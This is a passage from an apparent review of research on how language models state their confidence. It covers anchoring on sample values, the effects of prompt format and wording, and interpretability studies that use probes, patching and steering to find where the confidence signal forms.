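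Yang acknowledges that this design can't distinguish anchoring from following instructions. A user who writes that a text has exactly six errors is more or less asking for six. Confidence prompts have the same ambiguity, because a model could treat "Confidence: 85" as an arbitrary example or as a hint about the kind of number the user wants.

### Pulling and copying

An anchor could affect a model's answer in two ways. It could shift the whole estimate, so that an anchor of 65 also makes 40 and 50 more likely. Or it could only make the characters "65" more likely, because they have just appeared in the text. Token probabilities can separate these two effects, which is hard to do with sampled answers.

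In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) applied this approach to six older, small models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. The prompts followed the roulette-wheel experiment, with new questions and anchor pairs always 55 points apart. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of each reply from 0% to 100%, rather than sampling an answer, and averaged the replies weighted by these probabilities. The high anchor usually raised this average, by amounts that varied widely between models.

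The study also measured how much the anchor itself contributed to the probability of each reply. It divided the prompt into four parts (the scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate and the anchor number) and tried all 16 combinations of them. The anchor's contribution, known as its *Banzhaf value*, is the average of

log p(reply | other parts plus anchor) − log p(reply | other parts alone)

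over the eight possible combinations of the other three parts. A larger shift in the average reply did not always go with a larger contribution from the anchor, so a measured shift doesn't by itself reveal how the number produced it.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, studied the internals of four Qwen and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked 100 estimation questions, each with nine numeric options, and preceded each question with a sentence about a slot machine that included a number. The control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length, so that any difference came from the number and not the extra sentence. They also shuffled the options to average out position preferences. In the Qwen model trained to follow instructions, a low number lowered the average answer by 14% of the range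 of options, and a high one raised it by 20%. In the equivalent Llama model, the shifts were 6% and 2%.

They then traced which internal connections carried the anchor's effect on the choice between the correct option and the one matching the anchor. Low and high anchors worked through nearly the same parts of each model. In Llama, these were mostly in the earlier layers, which agrees with a similar analysis by Huang and colleagues, but in Qwen they were in the middle and later layers. Because the anchor was always one of the nine options, these pathways may partly serve to match a number to an earlier copy of itself.

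### Why uncertain answers move more

Owusu and colleagues summarise an earlier 2026 study by Owusu and Feldman, which found that confidence affects how far models yield to an anchor. Models could resist an anchor when they were confident, even if they were wrong, but remained susceptible when their confidence was low, even if they were accurate.

The reason could be the same as for list position, which mostly changes close choices. If an anchor lowers the log-odds of a model's preferred answer by 1, a probability of 0.99 falls only to 0.97, but a probability of 0.60 falls to 0.36.

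If an anchor shifts a model's answer, the model may therefore be uncertain. A developer could ask the same question in two separate conversations, adding an irrelevant number to each, low in one and high in the other. A large gap between the answers would suggest that the model is unsure. This takes only two requests and doesn't require access to token probabilities.

But like sampling agreement, this measure would miss firm misconceptions. It would also provide little information about a model that follows the anchor on nearly every question, as Qwen3-8B may do in Jhang's test. And it would need to distinguish between questions within one model, since a difference between confident and unconfident models wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check.

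### Sample values and worked examples

When the anchor is a sample confidence value, the relevant uncertainty is about which confidence number to write, not about the answer. A model with a strong default of 95 would be little affected by a sample value of 50, even if its answer were a guess.

The closest direct evidence comes from *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They asked 30 open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, and varied the scores in the worked examples. When the examples all had the same score, the models' ratings tended to collapse into a narrow range. Very high example scores raised the ratings and made them less varied. The ratings followed the token probabilities of the models' answers more closely when the example scores were close but not identical than when they were identical.

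Example scores influence stated confidence. They can shift its overall level and remove differences in confidence between questions. The result is limited because Zhang and colleagues judged the example scores by how closely the ratings agreed with token probability, not by how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. The examples also changed how well the models did the tasks, so some of the change in confidence may come from different answers.

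Examples could also help by showing a model how to use the scale. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, added three worked examples to a request for confidence on GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic problems) and TriviaQA (trivia questions). They asked for confidence before the model answered and compared it with the share of 100 sampled answers that were correct. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

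| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, three examples | TriviaQA, no examples | TriviaQA, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.0444 | 0.0423 | 0.2717 | 0.2802 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0455 | 0.0429 | 0.2459 | 0.2724 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0247 | 0.0237 | 0.1204 | 0.1217 |

The examples improved all three scores on GSM8K, but only by 4% to 6%. All three worsened on TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B's by 11%.

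Anchoring could produce this pattern. The models answered 93% to 96% of the GSM8K questions correctly on average, but only 49% to 65% of the TriviaQA questions. If the examples mostly raised the models' confidence, they would help on GSM8K, where the models are nearly always right, and hurt on TriviaQA, where they are often wrong. But the GSM8K examples may have shown the models how easy those problems are. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

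### A test with samples of 20, 50 and 90

The simplest test of whether sample values act as anchors is to use the same prompt with "Confidence: 20", "Confidence: 50" and "Confidence: 90" as the sample reply, but no one seems to have published it. The experimenter would first record the model's answer to each question, then show the model that answer and ask for its confidence in three new conversations that differ only in the sample value. Because the answer is fixed, any difference in stated confidence beyond the normal variation between repeated runs would be a format effect.

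The overall pull could be measured much as in the anchoring experiments:

pull = (average confidence with sample 90 − average confidence with sample 20) ÷ 70

If the averages were 92 and 85, the pull would be 0.1. If the pull is steady, the average for the sample of 50 should fall between the other two. If 20 and 50 lower confidence equally, the model may instead be treating any low sample as a sign that low numbers are acceptable.

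A fourth version with an unusual number such as 87 could detect copying. Models seldom choose 87 on a scale from 0 to 100, so a sudden increase in replies of exactly 87 would almost certainly come from the sample. If replies of 85 and 90 also increased, that would suggest the sample shifts answers toward nearby numbers too. Changing the scale might reduce copying. In another of Jhang's experiments, models repeated numbers from the question much less often on shorter scales, but their probability estimates became less accurate.

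The experimenter should also include a version without a sample number. Deleting the whole sample line would also shorten the prompt, and prompt length can itself affect confidence. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models gave the same partial reasoning higher confidence on average when the prompt contained additional context, and Zhang and colleagues found that irrelevant text raised stated confidence. Replacing the number with a placeholder avoids most of this problem. Jhang's prompts show the reply format as "Probability: NN%", and the Xs that Owusu and colleagues used serve the same purpose.

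The averages would show a shift in the overall level of the numbers but could miss a change in how the questions rank, which might happen if a sample value pulls some numbers further than others. Suppose a model gives 70 for one question and 75 for another when the prompt has no sample value. If it is less sure what number to give for the first question, a sample value of 90 might move that number 80% of the way to 90, to 86, and leave the other at 75. The first question would then rank above the second. The experimenter therefore also has to compare the ranking of the questions and the AUROC across the three sample values.

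## How wording, answer format and timing change the report

To find out how sure a model is, a developer can ask for a number, offer a list of labels, or let the model decline questions it might get wrong. If the model has one underlying level of confidence in each answer, all three methods should identify roughly the same answers as doubtful. They didn't in tests on small models. Larger models have given more consistent results, but in tests that varied the request much less.

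### A number, a label, or a choice to pass

Ghosh and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and pass marks before running their experiment, a practice called pre-registration. Five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each received 500 questions from each of six sets. The sets covered popular facts, obscure facts, deliberately hard factual questions and three levels of mathematics. For each question, the researchers asked for confidence in three formats:

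- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice to answer or pass, where a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and a pass scores 0

They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if the questions rank in the same order under two formats and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The pass mark was 0.60.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
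| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and choice to pass | −0.069 |
| Label and choice to pass | 0.247 |

A level shift alone would have left these correlations near 1, so the formats mostly disagreed about *which* questions deserved more confidence.

The scoring rule gives a second way to check the numbers. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2

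The expected score from answering is positive only when p, the probability of being correct, is above 2/3. At 0.9, answering earns 0.7 points on average and passing earns nothing, so a model whose stated 90 was a real estimate of p should always answer. But the models passed 26.8% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

The confidence number may be the less sensible of the two responses. On the 842 questions where Ghosh and colleagues could compare all their measures, the models were right only 28% of the time. At that accuracy, answering everything would lose nearly 1.2 points per question. Still, we can't tell from the 26.8% alone whether the models passed on the questions they would have got wrong, and models this small may have misapplied the rule.

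The pass mark, a correlation of 0.60, was also very hard to reach with these numbers, because about 87% of them were 90 or higher. Suppose a model gives 95 for 875 of 1,000 questions and 50 for the rest, and chooses to answer 730. Even if all 730 come from the group marked 95, the correlation is only 0.62. But this ceiling can't explain why the observed correlation was slightly negative, or why the correlation between labels and passes, which doesn't involve the numbers, was low. The labels had a separate problem in one of the five models, which had no instruction training and used almost only "certain" and "no idea".

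### What the question alone gives away

Ghosh and colleagues predicted that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated measure, followed by a *probe* (a small classifier that reads the model's internal states), with stated confidence last. Over all the test questions, the three had nearly the same ECE (0.043, 0.037 and 0.036, respectively). The Brier split on the 842 shared questions showed much clearer differences. The probe had a resolution of 0.052, well above that of the confidence labels but below that of sampling agreement. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, the calibrated labels never rose above 50%, so they would have rated no answer as more likely to be right than wrong.

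The probes used a model's state before it began to answer to predict whether its ten sampled answers would disagree more than usual. For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on only the words of the question, with more weight on rare words. At the earliest layer where a probe was informative, it did no better than the classifier in 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set, including 9 of the 11 with factual questions. At their best layers, the probes did better than the classifier, with an AUROC 0.04 to 0.13 higher on factual questions.

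An early signal of uncertainty may therefore come partly from the kind of question, such as one about an obscure person. Stated confidence could draw on the same clues, much as Xia and colleagues' simulated predictor used only a question's difficulty. However, the probes and word counts predicted disagreement between samples, not correctness, so comparing them doesn't show how much of stated confidence comes from the topic.

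### Larger models and smaller changes

Kale (2026), in *Look It Up*, found much better agreement between two ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for confidence on 100 factual questions. In one prompt, Kale told the model to rate its confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and in the other, to accompany its answer with a confidence score on the same scale. The two sets of numbers correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Sonnet, and at 0.84 and 0.86 when the models could search the web.

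These are ordinary (Pearson) correlations, which a few extreme values can dominate. If both prompts produced very low confidence on the same handful of questions, the correlation could be high even if the order of the others changed. It would also stay high if one prompt raised every number by 0.1. The result is good evidence that a light rewording doesn't scramble these models' confidence, but it doesn't show whether rewording raises or lowers confidence overall, or what happens when the format switches from numbers to labels.

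Xia and colleagues tested 11 models, from 7 billion parameters up to GPT-4o. They kept the request for confidence the same but reworded the instruction to answer, with variants such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Across ten variants, and counting only answers with the same meaning, stated confidence had a standard deviation of about 1 point out of 100 on science questions and 2 points on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. Confidence varied slightly less in larger models overall, but the trend was inconsistent across models and measures of confidence.

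Stated confidence also hardly changed when the answer did. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and compared confidence in the most common answer with confidence in the least common one. After allowing for variation among answers with the same meaning, the difference in stated confidence was about 3 points on the science questions and 7 on PopQA, compared with 18 and 25 for P(True). P(True) varied more under rewording (standard deviations of 5 and 7 points) but had a higher AUROC on both sets. Steadiness is only useful in a measure that also responds to the answer, because a model that always gives 95 would be perfectly steady.

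### Why the findings conflict

Tied values can make the same replies look very stable or completely unstable. Suppose a model rates ten answers under two wordings:

| Wording | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answers 3 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 95 | 95 each |
| Second | 95 | 90 | 95 each |

The numbers differ by an average of one point between the two wordings, so on the measure used by Xia and colleagues this model is almost perfectly robust. But the rank correlation is −0.11, because the only answer whose number stands out changes with the wording. Studies that use different measures can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the stability of a small model's confidence when its numbers crowd near the top of the scale, even if the model behaves the same way in each.

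The two groups of experiments also asked models for different things. Both of Kale's prompts requested a number on the same scale, while a choice to pass adds stakes and requires a decision. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because numbers and labels both express how likely the answer is to be right, yet their correlation in the Qwen models was only 0.126.

Model size is another plausible cause, because GPT-5 and Sonnet are far more capable than a model with 7 billion parameters. Giving a frontier model the same three formats would settle this, but nobody seems to have published that test. Until someone does, the correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 are evidence about rewording in strong models, and those from Ghosh and colleagues are evidence about changing the format in weak ones.

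### When a new format changes the task

A change of format can even stop a model from answering the question. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models 524 trivia questions. When the prompt requested a percentage, an average of 91.7% of the numbers were 95 or higher. Cacioli then tried ten verbal labels to spread the replies out, but accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models, which had previously answered more than half of the questions correctly.

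With the label prompt, the models had to classify their confidence in "the answer above" without giving any reasoning or explanation. The prompt contained no answer and no request for one, so the models probably often replied with a label alone. We can't tell from this experiment whether labels are better than numbers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* avoided the problem by letting the model answer first and asking for the number in a separate request.

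In Cacioli's results, each model gave nearly identical confidence numbers, most of them at the ceiling, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.68. But when Cacioli averaged the seven models' numbers for each question, the average correlated at 0.50 with the question's difficulty. The few replies below the ceiling carried some information about difficulty, though too little in any one model to be of much practical use.

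### Replies without a readable number

Software that uses stated confidence has to find a number in the reply, and the prompt can affect how often it succeeds. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave small models the same questions with different instructions, then asked for confidence in a follow-up. The table shows how often one of the models, Mistral-7B, gave a readable number.

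| Question set | Plain instruction, decimal requested | No explicit instruction, decimal requested | Plain instruction, percentage requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.2% | 98.8% | 32.4% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 4.6% | 100% | 13.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.6% | 99.4% | 10.0% |
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 20.6% | 100% | 77.6% |
| Advanced exam (MMLU-Pro) | 42.4% | 95.2% | 64.2% |

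The first two columns use the same request for confidence and differ only in the instruction that came with the original question. With that change, the model went from almost never giving a readable number on the sentiment task to nearly always giving one.

Missing confidence numbers can also bias the results. In Cacioli's experiment, replies to the percentage prompt were unreadable for 18.8% of right answers but 10.1% of wrong ones. If a model with 65% accuracy had those failure rates, discarding the unreadable replies would lower its apparent accuracy to about 63%. The bias would be much larger at Mistral's worst failure rates if the few readable replies came from unusual questions.

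Where most replies were readable, models were overconfident whether asked for a decimal or a percentage. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the five models that Karmakar and Chatterjee studied most closely stated confidence 60 to 78 points above their accuracy when asked for a decimal. Asking for a percentage instead changed this gap by less than 3 points in three of the models and widened it by 9 points in Phi-4-mini. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gap shrank from 60 to 32 points, but only one version of the question prompt gave enough readable percentages to include. The decimal request contained the sample value 0.8 and the percentage request contained 75%, so some of these differences could come from anchoring on those values.

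Sometimes the error is in the program that reads the replies. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked the five models to reason step by step on the science questions, but their program still looked for the answer at the start of each reply. Average accuracy seemed to fall from 80% to 14%. When they searched the same replies for the final answer, accuracy was 76%. A program could misread confidence in the same way, for example by picking up a percentage from the reasoning instead of the final rating.

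The researchers found no reliable link between parameter count and sensitivity to rewording among ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. However, they tested only small models and measured accuracy, not confidence.

### Confidence in the model's own answer

A chat model receives a conversation with markers that separate its own turns from the user's, so an experimenter can present the same answer as coming from either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* used this to test six open models, and later GPT-5.2, on MMLU questions. It placed each of the four options in either the model's turn or the user's and asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

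| How confidence was measured | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Verbal labels | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The effect varied widely between models. With percentages, it was 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points in Qwen3 30B. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

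Some extra confidence in its own answer is reasonable for a model, since it presumably chose that answer because it found it more likely than the alternatives. In this experiment, though, the researchers had inserted all four options, including three wrong ones, and the model had no way of knowing they had done so. Its confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method of asking, the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

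Presenting answers as the user's also improved ECE and the Brier score, but this may be mostly because the model's confidence was lower overall. Only a quarter of the options were correct, while the totals imply that the model's average confidence in its "own" answers was about 50% to 79%. Lowering every number would bring the average closer to 25% without making the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Comparing AUROC between the two framings would show whether that ability had improved too.

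### Wording that changes the evidence

Some changes of wording *should* change the probability a model gives. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a situation and a conclusion, and asked how probable the conclusion was before and after adding one more sentence. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The models were judging the probability of described events, not their confidence in their own answers.

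Each conclusion came with one sentence that supported it and another that counted against it, so Jhang could measure how far the evidence moved the model:

movement = (probability after supporting sentence − probability after opposing sentence) ÷ 2

If the two probabilities are 80% and 30%, the movement is 25 points. In all 15 model set-ups, the average movement was in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points. When the new sentence began with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned", movement was smaller in 13 set-ups, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. Hearsay is weaker evidence than an established fact, so this isn't a format effect. In several set-ups, hearsay also made the models move in the wrong direction more often, which is harder to justify.

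Jhang compared asking a model for one estimate with asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them. The five-estimate format reduced the share of replies at the extremes of the scale by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. It also changed how far the measured probability moved, with effects ranging from a drop of 13.7 points to a rise of 0.5. The same model can therefore seem more or less responsive to evidence depending on how many estimates it has to give. The data only give the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, so they can't show which format produces the better amount of movement.

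### Before and after answering

A model's answer, and any working that led to it, can be new evidence about whether the model is right. Kale (2026), *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models how likely they were to answer a question correctly, let them answer it, then asked how likely the answer was to be right. In mathematics, the later numbers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.61 for the earlier ones, and ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.21. Five open models improved much less, with AUROC rising from 0.59 to 0.62. The later numbers were better in nearly every comparison, but on logic questions the two commercial models' earlier numbers better separated right answers from wrong ones.

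The ECE values probably overstate how badly calibrated the commercial models are in normal use. Kale selected questions so that no more than 65% of a model's answers were right, and confidence that matches a model's usual accuracy looks too high on harder questions. The earlier and later numbers came from the same questions, so comparing them is still fair.

A model's confidence before and after it works through a problem can differ and still be well calibrated both times, because the model has more information afterward. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems of one kind and can't predict which ones. It should give 70 for all of them beforehand. After working through 1,000 of these problems, it might detect no error in 750 solutions, of which 675 are right, and signs of an error in the other 250, of which 25 are right. It should then give 90 for the first group and 10 for the second, which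 raises AUROC from 0.5 to 0.86.

The average is still 70 in this example, because 750 × 90 plus 250 × 10 equals 1,000 × 70. The average stays the same for any model that is calibrated at both times on the same questions and answers. If average confidence rises after answering, the model was miscalibrated at at least one of the two times, and more information can't be the whole explanation. One possible cause is that models give extra confidence to text in their own turn. Researchers should therefore compare the averages as well as ECE and AUROC.

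Kale also found evidence that some of the information is available before the model answers. One predictor used only the open models' internal states from before they answered, but was trained to match a probe applied afterwards. Its AUROC in mathematics was 0.652, about halfway between the 0.634 of a probe trained directly on the earlier states and the 0.668 of the later probe. The rest of the difference may depend on information that arises while the model works out its answer, although a better predictor might recover more of it.

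Web search gives a model new evidence too, and it made calibration worse in *Look It Up*. With search, GPT-5's accuracy on older facts rose from 76% to 91%, but its ECE also rose, from 0.10 to 0.17. Kale's explanation, overconfidence, doesn't fit these figures, because a model with 91% accuracy that gave 100% for every answer would have an ECE of only 0.09. Unless the accuracy and ECE figures cover different answers, GPT-5 must have been underconfident about some of the answers it gave with search.

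## What inside the model the number is based on

Comparing prompts can show that a confidence number changed, but not what the model based it on. With open models, researchers can investigate this more directly by reading the model's internal state and changing it while keeping the prompt the same.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones.

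A probe can show that activations contain some information, such as whether an answer is right, but the model may make no use of it. Researchers therefore also change the activations and see whether the number changes. In *patching*, they copy activations from one run of the model into another. In *ablation*, they replace activations with an average over many questions, which removes whatever was particular to the current one. In *steering*, they add a fixed list of numbers, called a direction:

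direction = average activations at high confidence − average activations at low confidence

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

If adding the direction to the model's activations raises stated confidence and subtracting the direction lowers it, the activations at that point influence the number. A large enough change to the activations can alter almost any output, so a good experiment also makes the same change somewhere it should have no effect.

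### A signal that forms just after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* used these methods to find out when Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence. The prompt gave a trivia question, the model's own earlier answer and a line break, then asked for one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, and the model wrote its label after it.

The model might compute its confidence only at that final colon, when it has to output a label. Or it might compute it while processing the answer, store the result and retrieve it later. The line break helps to decide between these accounts because it comes before the request for confidence, so the activations there can't depend on the request.

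| Where the researchers steered | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | None |
| First token of the answer | None |
| Last token of the answer | Clear |
| Line break after the answer | Clear, strongest at layers 21 to 25 of 62 |
| Next token after the line break | None |
| A colon inside the instructions | None |
| Final colon | Clear, strongest at layers 30 to 35 |

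Steering at the line break worked at earlier layers than steering at the final colon. This is what one would expect if the model stores a signal at the line break and moves it to the colon later.

Patching gave similar results. The researchers first replaced the answer's tokens with averages, so the model no longer had access to the answer, and its stated confidence fell to the lowest label. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered part of the confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none. Ablating the line break in an otherwise normal run only partly disrupted the confidence labels.

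The line break seems to hold more than a copy of the answer. When the researchers moved its activations from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, the model stated lower confidence on the second question, although that question and its answer hadn't changed. Activations from another high-confidence question had no such effect. If the line break held only a copy of the answer, both swaps should have caused about the same disruption.

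They then blocked particular tokens from reading others, using a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon from reading the line break changed up to 21% of the numbers. Blocking it from reading the question and answer changed about 10%, the same as in a control, so the model wasn't computing its confidence anew at the colon. The line break can't be the only route, because about four-fifths of the numbers stayed the same even when the colon couldn't read it. With the longer label prompt, blocking the colon from reading the line break had no effect beyond the control, perhaps because the signal also travelled through the hundred or more tokens of instructions.

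The line break played the same role when Gemma gave a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label. Numbers and labels were about equally informative, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71. The result also held on mathematics and exam questions, in Qwen 2.5 7B, and mostly in Magistral Small 24B, a reasoning model. In Magistral, ablating the line break alone had little effect because the written reasoning contained much of the same information.

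Numbers and labels can therefore start from the same signal and still disagree, since each format may convert the signal differently. The replication across formats covered only Gemma, while Ghosh and colleagues found the very low correlations between formats in Qwen2.5 models.

It is harder to establish what the signal contains. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The paper concludes that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But the answer's average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75. So whatever else goes into stated confidence doesn't seem to make it a better guide to correctness than average token probability.

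### Components that push the number up

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make it confident when it is wrong. They studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. Each layer of these models contains *attention heads*, which move information between tokens, and an *MLP block*, which transforms each token's activations separately.

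To measure a model's leaning towards high numbers before it wrote one, they used the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities:

leaning = average score of six high numbers (70 to 99) − average score of six low numbers (0 to 30)

They replaced wrong answers in the conversation with the correct ones and kept the cases where this sharply reduced the leaning. They then traced which components accounted for the drop. In Qwen these were mostly MLP blocks in the last third of the layers, and eight of the top ten on one set of questions reappeared on the other two sets. Removing the 3,000 most important connections between components, less than 0.6% of the total, reduced the leaning by 74% to 79% in both models.

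The evidence so far could mean that the components detect the correct answer and lower the number in response. Zhao and colleagues tested this in Qwen by substituting other answers. In one example, the model had wrongly answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation.

| Substituted answer | Example | Average change in leaning | Top ten components in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
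| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated text of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

A change of −8.5 divides the odds of a high number over a low one by nearly 5,000. Replacing the model's own answer with a plausible wrong one had almost the same effect as replacing it with the correct one, and "board game" had a slightly larger effect. The effect came from removing the model's own answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components make the model confident in what it said, whether or not it is true.

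Truth may still influence the number. Zhao and colleagues had selected errors where the correct answer lowered the leaning. In other cases the correct answer raised it, and a search on those cases found a top ten that shared no components with the first. The substitution result therefore applies to one kind of overconfident error.

The components also depended somewhat on wording. The first row below is the original request, so its overlap is 10 by definition.

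| Request for confidence | Average change in leaning | Top ten components in common |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | −7.07 | 10 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | −10.63 | 8 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | −3.75 | 7 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | −3.35 | 6 |

The model has 612 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, so two random sets of ten would usually share none. An overlap of six to eight is strong evidence of a shared mechanism. But the size of the drop varied threefold, so wording considerably affected how much a change of answer moved the leaning.

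Weakening the components improved calibration, though not always in a useful way. For Llama on questions about obscure facts, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same, so the stronger steering probably made the confidence numbers worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The components, or the direction used to steer them, seem to carry some useful information along with the overconfidence.

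### A willingness to stand by the answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* proposes that the model's readiness to commit to an answer accounts for any part of the number that comes from neither the form of the request nor knowledge of the answer.

The experiment had two stages. In the first, a model answered a question and then rated its confidence, without being told what would follow. In the second, the model saw its answer again and decided whether to send it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". The experiment tested how well the first-stage confidence predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model would later send it. Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without written reasoning.

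| Measure | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for commitment minus AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to 0.14 |
| Stated confidence, labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.05 to 0.26 |
| Stated confidence, number | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.25 |

Stated confidence usually predicted the model's decision much better than it predicted correctness. Token probability predicted both about equally well, and it predicted correctness better than stated confidence did.

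A gap like this doesn't prove that stated confidence reflects anything besides knowledge. Suppose a model's numbers are well calibrated, and it commits to an answer exactly when its number is above 70. The numbers then predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predict correctness less well, because an answer marked 80 is wrong a fifth of the time.

The paper therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for:

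remainder = stated confidence − (a + b × token probability)

The constants a and b are the values that make the formula fit best. Suppose two answers both have a token probability of 0.6, and the model gives one the label for 85% and the other the label for 65%. If the difference reflected extra knowledge, the first answer should be right more often. But across the eight combinations of model and question set, the remainder of the label ratings after removing token probability predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49. The same remainder predicted commitment in all eight, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Removing stated confidence from token probability instead left a remainder that still predicted correctness, with an AUROC of 0.69.

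This is good evidence that the stated confidence number has a third source, besides knowledge and prompt format. It varied from question to question while the prompt stayed the same, so a fixed format effect can't explain it. It also carried no detectable information about whether the answer was right, so it isn't knowledge in the sense that matters to a user. The general pattern held under a second, more neutral wording of the commitment request.

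"Willingness to stand by an answer" is an interpretation, though. The analysis shows that something unrelated to correctness affects both the rating and the later decision. It could be a disposition to commit, or some feature of the answer, such as a familiar-sounding name, that makes a model rate it highly and stand by it. The result held after the paper controlled for question difficulty, which rules out difficulty as the explanation but not other features.

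The number format sometimes hid this source. On one question set, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers, so the numbers could predict almost nothing. Its labels on the same questions still predicted its later decisions.

Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120B, showed the same gap in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. The comparison with token probability is less clear for these models. Stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven combinations where both were available, perhaps because a reasoning model has largely determined its answer before it writes the final letter.

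The activations of Gemma 4 fit the commitment account. Immediately after the answer, before the commitment request appeared, a probe predicted the model's coming decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Some difference is unavoidable, because the decision is the model's own future output, while correctness depends on facts the model may not have. The rise in the decision probe's AUROC is stronger evidence. It was only 0.68 at the end of the question, so most of the signal arose once the model had answered.

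### Does the signal control behaviour?

A signal can predict a decision without causing it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for causation in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by steering Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence on four-option questions that also allowed it to abstain. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

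They built the direction from the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so it reflected some tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer. It also came from token probabilities, so the result isn't direct evidence about the stated number. The commitment study provides that evidence for Gemma 4. Steering along only the part of the stated-confidence direction that token probability didn't share still changed how often the model abstained, mainly by making it abstain more.

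In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after they allowed for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at identifying correct answers. Abstention was not very accurate either. GPT-4o got 36.3% of the questions wrong when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions, enough to have avoided every error, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% on the full set.

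The wording of the instruction affected whether Gemma 3 acted on its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues told the model to abstain when its confidence was below a given threshold, but it abstained less than 5% of the time at every threshold below 80%. They had to reword the instruction before the model followed it properly.

The results also suggest that confidence can begin to form before the model answers. Activations just before Gemma answered a multiple-choice question explained up to 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. In the trivia experiment, activations just before the answer contained much less of this information, and steering them had no effect. The difference is probably because a model can compare the candidate answers before responding when the prompt lists them.

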